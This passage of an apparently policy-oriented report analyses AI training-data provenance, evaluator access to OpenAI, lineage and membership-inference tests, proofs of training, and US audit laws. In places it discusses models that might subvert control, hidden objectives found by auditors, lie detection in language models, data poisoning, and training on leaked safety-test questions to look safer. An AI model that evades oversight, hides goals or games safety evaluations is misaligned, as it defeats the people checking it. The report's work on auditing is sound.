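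OpenAI's November description favours Apollo's reading that it would see more. For the first stage alone, OpenAI offered selected models and checkpoints, both plural, as well as relevant training data and records of its interventions in training. But "selected" and "relevant" gave OpenAI discretion over what to share, and Apollo had described its access as "scoped". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

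Access to one part of one model's training would not be enough to assess the four claims in Apollo's scope. Assessing OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage models to subvert control requires evidence from each training stage that could have encouraged it. Assessing its claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use requires records of that use, which training records would not include. Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". As an outside group, Nightingale may have relied on Apollo's account of what OpenAI offered.

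Extra computing power would not easily make up for missing training records. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and found that auditors could sometimes trade one resource for another. More test questions and computing power helped auditors measure bias between two groups more than access to a model's internals did. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that had substituted false answers. The experiments did not vary access to training records, but the paper cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model questions did not.

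A scope this narrow would prevent a provenance auditor from examining most of a model's training history. An auditor who saw only one stage of fine-tuning could check the examples used there, but could not tell what the model had learned from earlier data. Neither OpenAI nor Apollo has publicly suggested that a supplier's licence caused the restriction. As far as the public evidence shows, their dispute was about what OpenAI itself was willing to show.

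The dispute is also an early test of Apollo's right to discuss its limits. Apollo used that right before it had published a report, and OpenAI's head of research complained publicly. After a response like that, an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may speak less freely, even if its contract permits it to speak. Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks on December 5.

### Leaks to rivals and evaluators' independence

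The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic had used AI to speed up its research, which NPR cites as an example of what outside evaluators can reveal. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that METR would examine its largest reinforcement learning run. An evaluator who worked on both projects could learn a method at one company that would help the other.

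According to Reuters, the companies discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two laboratories at once. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI approves the evaluator's staff, screens them for conflicts of interest and supplies the devices they use on site. All of these measures address the information an evaluator might take away, and none requires control over the published report.

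Control over the report guards against a different leak, in which a rival learns a secret from the report itself. The developer can prevent this by removing only the secret. A detailed recipe for filtering training data could save a competitor months of work, while a statement that the data contained leaked test questions would save it very little. The fear of leaks therefore justifies letting the developer make narrow redactions, but not giving it approval over whole reports. OpenAI's November terms are closer to this position than its 2025 contracts were.

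Some measures against leaks would damage independence in other ways. An employee who watched the evaluators would learn which leads they were following, and other employees might say less in front of that colleague. A ban on working at two laboratories would make evaluators more dependent on their one host, particularly if it covered whole organisations. If it covered only individuals, METR could still send different people to OpenAI and Anthropic.

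Evaluators also object that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. The objection applies strongly to training data, because the composition of a fine-tuning dataset may be both a valuable secret and the reason a model learned to cheat. A report that omitted the composition could still blame the dataset, but other researchers could not check the explanation.

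The developers also choose who examines them. OpenAI picked its four assessors, and Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, and the two organizations have not yet settled the details.

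Neither side is well placed to judge every redaction, because OpenAI has a reason to overstate how much a rival could learn from a passage, and an evaluator may not know enough about competitors to see the danger. A third party that had read both versions could decide whether a cut protected a secret or only OpenAI's reputation. Unless a law makes audits mandatory, evaluators would have to negotiate for such a reviewer. Transluce came closest with its access to the board committee.

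### Data that belongs to someone else

It is unclear whether any of the agreements covers data that OpenAI licenses from other companies. Transluce's account of its terms does not mention such data. The "relevant training data" offered to Apollo could include it, or could mean only material that OpenAI made itself.

OpenAI can share much of the other material with evaluators without outside permission, because it produced the checkpoints, monitoring records and safety documents itself, and its own models generated the rollouts. It is more likely to need permission for the tasks behind the rollouts and the fine-tuning examples, if it bought them from vendors. Transcripts could also contain licensed text.

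OpenAI would still need these suppliers' consent unless its contracts with them already allowed the access. The contractor exception in an NDA like Common Paper's might cover an evaluator working on OpenAI's premises, though contractors are not usually unpaid nonprofits that publish their own findings. Working on site would not help under terms like ContentX's.

OpenAI could ask its existing suppliers to let evaluators see the data in its secure on-site environment. It could also write an exception for evaluators into new licences, which would be simpler than seeking consent after an audit has begun.

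The 2025 definition of confidential information also covered facts about OpenAI's suppliers, whether or not the suppliers wanted them kept secret. If the 2026 agreements use similar wording, OpenAI could ask evaluators to remove a supplier's name from what they publish even if the supplier had no objection. Readers would not be able to tell whether the supplier had insisted on secrecy.

Apollo's attestation procedure might help tell these cases apart. Apollo could ask OpenAI to state formally that it withheld a particular class of data from the assessment because a licence required it to, not because it preferred to. OpenAI could do so without naming the supplier, unless the licence also prohibited disclosing that it existed. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal where it affected Apollo's conclusions.

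## What can be tested without opening the contracts

An auditor who cannot see a developer's records can still test the model, or accept a mathematical proof about its training that keeps the data hidden. Auditors can often identify the base model with these methods, but individual training texts are much harder to identify.

### What more access is worth

The hidden-objective exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The successful team had both the model's weights and its training data, so one cannot tell from the result how much each helped.

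Goyal and colleagues' own three simulated audits measured how much access to a model's internals, more queries and more computing power each helped.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had enough computing power to use them. Giving the auditor access to the model's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

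In the second task, the auditor had to catch a developer that reported the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layers added about 0.11 more.

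The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals scored 0.90 on the same scale. With access to one hidden layer, an auditor scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. But detectors with the most data and full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds.

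None of the three audits varied access to training data, so they cannot show how much a provenance auditor loses without it. Lacking that data probably matters more than lacking access to the model's internals did in the first task, where the model's answers already contained everything the auditor needed.

 

### Comparing two models' weights

Users recognised the base model of Cursor's Composer 2 from a name left in a web address. Statistical lineage tests check whether two models are more alike than they would be if their developers had trained them separately, so they don't depend on finding a leftover name.

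*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for an auditor who has both models' weights. It relies on the units within a neural network layer having no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. Developers usually start from random weights, so the seventh unit in one model has no particular relation to the seventh unit in another. But if one developer started from the other's model, the units still line up, because further training changes them without reordering them.

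With 99 random shuffles, the test works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights in each layer and add up the results. The test statistic is minus this total, so a higher value means that the models are closer.
2. Shuffle the first model's units at random and calculate the statistic again. Do this 99 times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as close to the second model as the original was. Call this number *k*.
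4. Calculate the p-value, *p* = (1 + *k*) / (99 + 1).

If the models are independent, the original ordering is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 shuffled copies, so a p-value of 0.01 would come up by chance one time in 100. Zhu and colleagues got 0.01 when they compared Meta's Llama 2 with Code Llama, which Meta built from it, meaning that none of the shuffled copies was as close as the original. They got 0.98 for Llama 2 and the first Llama, which are independent, meaning that 97 of the 99 copies were at least as close.

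With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, and an auditor who used that threshold to compare a model with 100 unrelated candidates would get about one false alarm. Zhu and colleagues also have a faster version of the test, which pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the pairs follow the original order. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs among 21 models. Developers had made one of those models by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

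A developer that wants to hide its base model can defeat both versions by shuffling the units before release. Zhu and colleagues designed a third version to withstand this. It worked on every related pair they tried, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but it has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms.

These tests establish that two models are related without showing which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers the order by using a third model from the same family. The changes that lead from a parent to two of its descendants usually point in unrelated directions, but the changes that lead from one descendant to the parent and to the other descendant overlap, because both involve undoing the first descendant's training. The method picked the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions about pairs of language models.

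These tests would help the auditor of Larkfield, the invented developer, only if Larkfield's partner handed over the base model's weights. They also would not expose Larkfield's training on another company's chatbot's outputs, because Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even when one learned from the other's outputs.

### Comparing two models' answers

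An auditor without access to the weights or training data can still test whether one model was derived from another by comparing their outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that requires only the ability to send prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models.

The auditor sends the same short random prompts to the suspected derivative, its possible parent and a set of control models. The prompts are chosen so that the next word is hard to predict, and the auditor records the first token of each answer. The similarity between two models is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match. A derived model should agree with its parent more often than with any control.

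Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 prompts, and the suspect model's answers match the possible parent's on 400 of them and those of the closest of ten control models on 300. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 trials, so this is good evidence of descent. If the closest control had matched on 380, chance could easily explain the gap, and the test would not support a claim of descent. The suspect's answers must match the parent's more often than they match any control's, by a large enough margin to pass a statistical test. The method uses a stricter threshold for some comparisons to keep the overall risk of a statistical false alarm at 5%.

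Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the pairs it flagged were truly parent and child, and it found 80% to 90% of the true pairs. When Li and colleagues ran the test on their own collection of 176 models, it found 146 of 160 true pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

The 5% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two medical models from unrelated companies may agree often because they learned from similar texts, and that agreement would look suspicious in comparison with general-purpose control models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Heavy further training can also hide a real relationship between models.

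Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the suspect model's developer is not trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method, makes a similar assumption and needs the source model's scores for each possible next token. An auditor could reasonably use either method to decide which developer to question, but I'd want more than one positive result before anyone alleged a breach of contract.

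Both methods require a candidate model to test. If Larkfield's partner had never released its model, the auditor could not test it, and negative results for every public model would not identify the partner.

Distillation is easier to detect if the other developer prepared for it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for models distilled from a "teacher" whose outputs carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In trials with 100 watermark keys, the rate of false accusations matched the rate the tester had chosen. The chatbot's owner could use such a test on Larkfield's model only if it had watermarked the answers before Larkfield collected them.

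### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training set. Models tend to give a higher probability to text they have trained on, so an unusually high probability is evidence that the text was included. This evidence is weak for a single document, because a routine press release or an article quoted at length on other websites will also score highly, even if the model never trained on it.

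Even a test that is right far more often than chance can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose it flags 10% of the texts that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. If an auditor runs it on 100,000 texts, of which 100 were in the data, the test will flag about 10 of those and 999 of the others, so only about one accusation in 100 will be correct.

Evidence that a model trained on a particular text also fades as training continues. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured the correlation between the probability a model gives to a text and when the model trained on it, which was typically between 0.001 and 0.1. They could still detect it by pooling many texts, using about 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo models. After one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, detecting the order of its earlier data took 256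 million tokens of queries. Membership inference on a single article is therefore likely to be weak evidence about a large model with a long training run.

Pooling works much better if the auditor has comparable texts that the developer could not have used, like the problems in a FrontierMath holdout set. A newspaper would struggle to find such texts, because articles published after the model's training ended cover different events, and the model may give them lower probabilities for that reason alone.

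Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their data, so only a model built from a developer's base model should tend to assign higher probability to texts that came late in that developer's shuffle. They tested more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, a result as strong would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million trials.

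The same method exposed an apparent error in the public documentation for one Pythia model. According to the documentation, the developers trained the model on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but the order of the data was very strong evidence that they used the version with duplicates.

To run this test, an auditor needs the base developer's training texts in order, which a contract may protect. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose only the order in which it trained on a harmless subset, such as Wikipedia articles. Larkfield's partner could do that without revealing any licensed text, but it would still have to agree to help.

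### Proofs that keep the data hidden

The tests so far look for traces that training left in a model. A developer can instead produce evidence during training. The developer first creates a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset that it cannot later match to different data. It then proves that it trained the model on that dataset.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record fingerprints of the data and the model at every training step, then replay a random sample of steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change in the model. The resulting certificate shows which data went into the run and lets a verifier check whether a particular text was included. If OpenAI had trained o3 this way, Epoch AI could have searched for the exact wording of its FrontierMath problems, though the search would have missed reworded problems because their fingerprints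 would be different.

The method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use on a model with 2.02 billion parameters. Replaying 1% of the training steps was enough to almost always catch undeclared data in the amount an attacker would need to poison a model. Smaller additions are harder to catch. If a developer added undeclared data to 300 steps, replaying a random 1% of steps would miss the data entirely about 5% of the time. This rises to about 82% if the data is in only 20 steps, which might be enough to hold a set of leaked test questions.

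Liu and Sharma's practical version also depends on a disguised program on the developer's own computers, and they assume the developer cannot forge or alter it. The verifier needs the model's starting state and at least its finished weights, and also needs the training data to run every check. The method is therefore better suited to open models than to Larkfield's.

A zero-knowledge proof requires less trust and lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. A zero-knowledge proof of training can show that a model resulted from running a stated procedure on a committed dataset, while hiding both the data and the weights.

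The difficulty is the time these proofs take. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems. The largest model among them was an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters, and proving its training took 882 seconds per step. Liu and Sharma cite another system that takes less than a second per step for a model of about that size, but they still consider such methods too slow to be practical.

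Proofs of fine-tuning have reached larger models by covering only a small add-on while the base model stays fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that proving one training step on a single example takes 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that this is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues note that it does not give the size of its model. A laptop can check its final proof in about a fifth of a second.

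Even if proving the fine-tuning took little compute, the proof would leave out most of Larkfield's provenance, because it would not cover how the base model was made.

Liang and colleagues' system proves how well a finished model scores on texts that the auditor chooses. It handles a 13-billion-parameter model in 131 seconds for the operations it covers. It proves nothing about the data used to train the model, and Liang and colleagues warn readers not to treat its certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

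Secure hardware is the third option. A protected area of a chip runs the training program and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program and its inputs. Xia and colleagues say this approach is fast but requires the verifier to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. They give no cost or model size for it.

| Method | What it proves | Reported cost | Largest model reported |
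|---|---|---|---|
| Training witness (Liu and Sharma) | The run used the declared data, subject to random checks | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | The model came from a stated procedure and a committed dataset | From under a second to 882 seconds per step | About 10 million parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (*VeriLoRA*) | Each update to the add-on followed the stated procedure | 122 to 249 seconds per step | 13 billion parameters |
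| Secure hardware | A chip ran the stated program on the stated inputs | No figure from Xia and colleagues | No figure from Xia and colleagues |

Some of these proofs would let an auditor check facts about a dataset without seeing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and model and proves that it trained the model on that data. Auditors can then request a calculation on the hidden data, such as a count of leaked test questions, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. Liang and colleagues list ZkAudit as taking 328 seconds per training step for a model with 3.5 million parameters.

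A supplier might still object, because a ban on indirect use, like ContentX's, could cover such a calculation. The developer may also object, because zero-knowledge proofs of training do not hide the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure is often a trade secret itself.

### Licences and labels

A fingerprint identifies a file's contents but doesn't show how the developer got the file. An e-book bought from a publisher and an exact copy from a pirate library have the same fingerprint. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs' remaining claim depended on how Anthropic got the books, so proof that it had trained on them could not have settled the claim.

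Tests also cannot show what a licence allowed. Alexi and Fastcase disagree about what their licence permitted, so proof of what Alexi trained on would not settle their dispute.

Labels have the same weakness. Larkfield could commit to a dataset that falsely lists the chatbot's answers as the work of its paid writers, then give a valid proof that it had trained on that dataset.

A supplier could sign a fingerprint of the files it delivers. The news publisher's signature would show an auditor that Larkfield's copy of the archive came from the publisher, but the clause that keeps their deal secret would stop Larkfield from sharing the signature. Even if the publisher let Larkfield share it, the auditor would learn only where the files came from, unless the publisher also signed a statement that Larkfield could train on them.

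## American law: California's training-data summaries and Illinois's audits

If a news publisher signs a statement about the archive it delivered, a statute can make Larkfield show that statement to others, but no technical method can. Since January 2026, California has required developers to post a summary of their training data. This law addresses training provenance but gives nobody access to the data or the licences. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors, who will see confidential records but will examine catastrophic risk rather than training provenance.

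### What California developers must post

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use, paid or free, to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, and developers must post documentation again before each new release or substantial modification. The current text is section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, which appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

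The documentation must include a "high-level summary of the datasets used", covering twelve items. A provenance auditor would want several of them: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material, when the data was gathered, and when the developer first used it. Other items include the number and types of data points, any personal information, and how the developer cleaned or modified the data.

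The law is much weaker on model lineage. A summary must say whether the developer used synthetic data, but it need not name the model that produced the data. No required item covers the base model. The law concerns data "used by the developer" for training, and Larkfield could argue that only its partner used the data behind the base model. On that reading, Anysphere could have posted a summary for Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi K2.5.

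Section 3111 exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it has no exception for trade secrets. It does not mention contracts either, so a developer cannot rely on an NDA as a statutory reason to omit an item.

It is less clear whether the developer must name its licensors. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced the stricter "description of each dataset" with "high-level summary". The firm thinks this recognizes that a developer's selection of datasets may itself be proprietary. But it doubts that one collective summary of all the datasets is enough, and asks whether a developer could comply by listing its sources without matching suppliers to datasets. Parker notes in *California's AB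 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted summaries by January 2026. Hattingh thought it would be highly unusual for information at the summaries' level of detail to qualify as a trade secret. That helps California defend the law, but it also suggests that an auditor would learn little from them that competitors could not already guess.

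The invented developer Larkfield shows how far two summaries of the same data could differ.

| Item in section 3111 | A sparse answer | An answer an auditor could use |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Websites, news publishers and contractors | The supplier of each dataset |
| Number of data points | More than a billion | A range for each dataset |
| Bought or licensed | Some datasets | Which datasets |
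| Collection period | 2015 onwards, continuing | Dates for each dataset |
| Synthetic data | Yes | The chatbot's name and the number of answers |

The law clearly does not require the chatbot's name, but whether the other sparse answers would comply depends on what "high-level" means. Even a fuller summary would not show an author whether Larkfield had trained on a particular book. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about an illustrator, who might learn of a dataset and a collection period to investigate but could not expect a searchable list of individual works.

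The vague wording also affects how much a confidentiality contract lets a developer disclose. A compelled-disclosure clause typically lets Larkfield reveal only what the law requires. If "news publishers" satisfies section 3111, naming the publisher would be voluntary and would breach the clause that keeps their deal secret. If the law requires the name, Larkfield can post it after warning the publisher. Given that uncertainty, a cautious lawyer would probably choose the general description, because the publisher has an obvious reason to sue over a breach.

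Section 3111 gives nobody the right to compare a summary with the data, so readers could not tell if Larkfield had mislabelled the chatbot's answers. A plaintiff who later inspected the data in a lawsuit might discover the mislabelling, and the summary could then be evidence of what Larkfield had told the public.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025 to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. On January 16, 2026, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. The law would "gut the AI industry", it argued, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

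xAI's free-speech claim is that California is compelling it to speak. Its vagueness claim is that the law does not explain in enough detail how to comply. The takings claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government must pay for private property that it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as such property, and xAI says that publishing its secrets would destroy their value.

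xAI's vagueness and takings claims are in tension. If "high-level" is so vague that a few general sentences might satisfy it, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to disclose anything valuable. But litigants often make alternative arguments, and a company that cannot tell how much it must disclose has some reason to fear that it will have to disclose valuable information.

xAI presented the takings claim in two forms. The more ambitious is that AB 2013 takes its property outright, as if the state had built a road across its land. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over trade secrets. xAI locates its secrets in its judgments about which datasets to use and how to use them, and Hattingh replies that a company can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing a new filtering method.

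The second form of the claim is that the law interferes with xAI's property so severely that it amounts to a taking. Courts weigh the economic harm, the rule's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it. On public purpose, Hattingh mentions that information about training data can help people assess the risks of poisoned data and leaked test questions. On expectations, California already requires disclosures about products such as pesticides and cookware, and there is no long legal tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data.

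Hattingh also sees points in xAI's favour. Disclosing the information only to a regulator might serve some of the public interest. California can defend the law as a condition of doing business in the state, but that defence is weaker for systems released before the law existed, because their developers can no longer choose to stay out.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026 (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*). He first found that xAI was entitled to sue because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against the company, which made the threat of enforcement credible, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

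To get the injunction, xAI also had to show that it was likely to win. For the takings claim, it had to show that the information it would have to post was a trade secret, but Bernal found its case too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

Bernal left open whether AB 2013 is constitutional. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An injunction requires a likelihood of prevailing, which is a higher standard, but xAI could still win with better evidence.

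xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes the brief). California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state on the speech claim. Its July brief, described in Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

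On November 18, xAI asked the appeals court to reverse Bernal's decision. Popular AI found no ruling as of November 28, and California can enforce the law in the meantime.

The case concerns xAI's own secrets, not those of a company that licensed data to it. A developer that used the same argument to avoid naming a licensor would have to explain why the name was valuable to competitors. It would also have to prove that the information was secret without describing it, which xAI failed to do in March. Courts can make this easier by accepting the details under seal, as one did with Fastcase's licence.

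### What Illinois auditors can see

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

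The Illinois law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this and related duties, such as publishing a report on each new model.

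The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality requirements. These restrictions are much like those Anthropic set for the plaintiffs' experts in *Bartz*, but no judge oversees the audit to resolve disagreements about which materials are necessary. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to have the required audit, and might argue that an audit without proper access does not count.

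The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, which should help readers notice if it saw no training records. But the Act gives the auditor no right to publish anything itself.

A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its own trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to disclose how they limit catastrophic risks, also exempt trade secrets, as Hattingh notes. (SB 53 has whistleblower protections as well.)

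Illinois's list of reasons for redaction does not include a supplier's NDA, and the trade secrets the list protects are the developer's. Larkfield could not properly redact the publisher's name just because it had promised to. It could try arguing that its choice of suppliers was its own trade secret, or that it had to redact the publisher's secrets to comply with the state law against misappropriating them. The second argument is plausible for unpublished licence terms but weak for a name whose disclosure would merely be embarrassing.

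The state would struggle to test either argument. The developer sends officials the redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted one. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a court might obtain it later. The Act exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to receive some anyway.

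### The proposed federal audits

Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents a federal bill, H.R. 9925, as a single national standard for the largest developers. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI endorsed it in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

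The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit, in wording close to Illinois's. Very large developers would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. All three reviews in the table apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

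| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Continuous, with reports at least every six months |
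| Reviewer's access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted and on request |
| What officials receive | The redacted report | The redacted report and, it appears, an unredacted copy | The full report and, on request, supporting materials |
| Review of redactions | No procedure | Left to possible regulations | By the Under Secretary, within 30 days of an official's request |

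The entry on unredacted copies is uncertain. The bill's audit provisions mention only a redacted report, but a later subsection requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

Verification organisations would have much stronger rights than the evaluators at OpenAI. A developer's confidentiality requirements would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The organisation would have to describe any material limit on its access, something Apollo had to negotiate for. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy first.

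If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary could read the full report and decide whether the bill allowed the redaction. This would provide the neutral reader that voluntary evaluations mostly lack. However, the bill allows redaction of "trade secrets" without specifying whose, so a developer could remove a supplier's secrets from the public version more easily than under Illinois's wording.

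### Supplier contracts under the two audit laws

Neither the Illinois Act nor the federal bill expressly overrides a confidentiality clause between a developer and its supplier. The Illinois Act restricts only contracts that would stop employees who work on safety risks from reporting dangers or violations. The federal bill mentions confidentiality obligations for cases where a model's deployment is secret for security reasons, and in those cases it lets the developer postpone its public report on the model.

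Both texts create a legal duty to show auditors what they reasonably need, with no exception for material that belongs to someone else. That duty is enough to trigger an ordinary compelled-disclosure clause.

A developer whose contract lacks such a clause, as NVIDIA's data agreement does, risks a penalty if it refuses the auditor access and a lawsuit from the supplier if it grants access. The supplier could cite the Illinois Act's provision that it does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A court may well decline to punish a company for obeying a statute, but legislators could have removed the doubt by expressly protecting disclosures to the auditor.

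### Whether the auditors would look at training data

The Illinois Act does not require developers to document training data or name a base model. An auditor could still need training records to check a promise in a developer's framework. Suppose Larkfield grew large enough for the Act to apply and said in its framework that it searches its training data for leaked safety-test questions. Training on those questions could make a model look safer than it is. The auditor could ask for evidence of the search, and perhaps for the news archive itself. If Larkfield had made no such promise in its framework, it could reply that the audit did not require the archive.

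The federal compliance audit has the same limitation, because it tests whether a developer follows its framework. A verification organisation would also judge whether the framework was adequate. It could conclude that a developer with no defence against poisoned data was not managing its risks properly, and could ask to inspect the data. None of these reviewers would have a reason to check whether Larkfield's licence permitted training, unless the answer affected catastrophic risk.

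Both laws' 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold counts the original training run and later modifications. If a base model took 0.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a second developer added 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the finished model would apparently qualify at 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, even though neither company had exceeded the threshold alone. The second developer could not calculate that total if its supplier kept the first figure confidential.

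The federal bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order the suspension of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, unless it provided otherwise. Officials would need to know which models a developer had distilled from which to enforce such an order, but the bill would not require developers to keep or publish a record of this.

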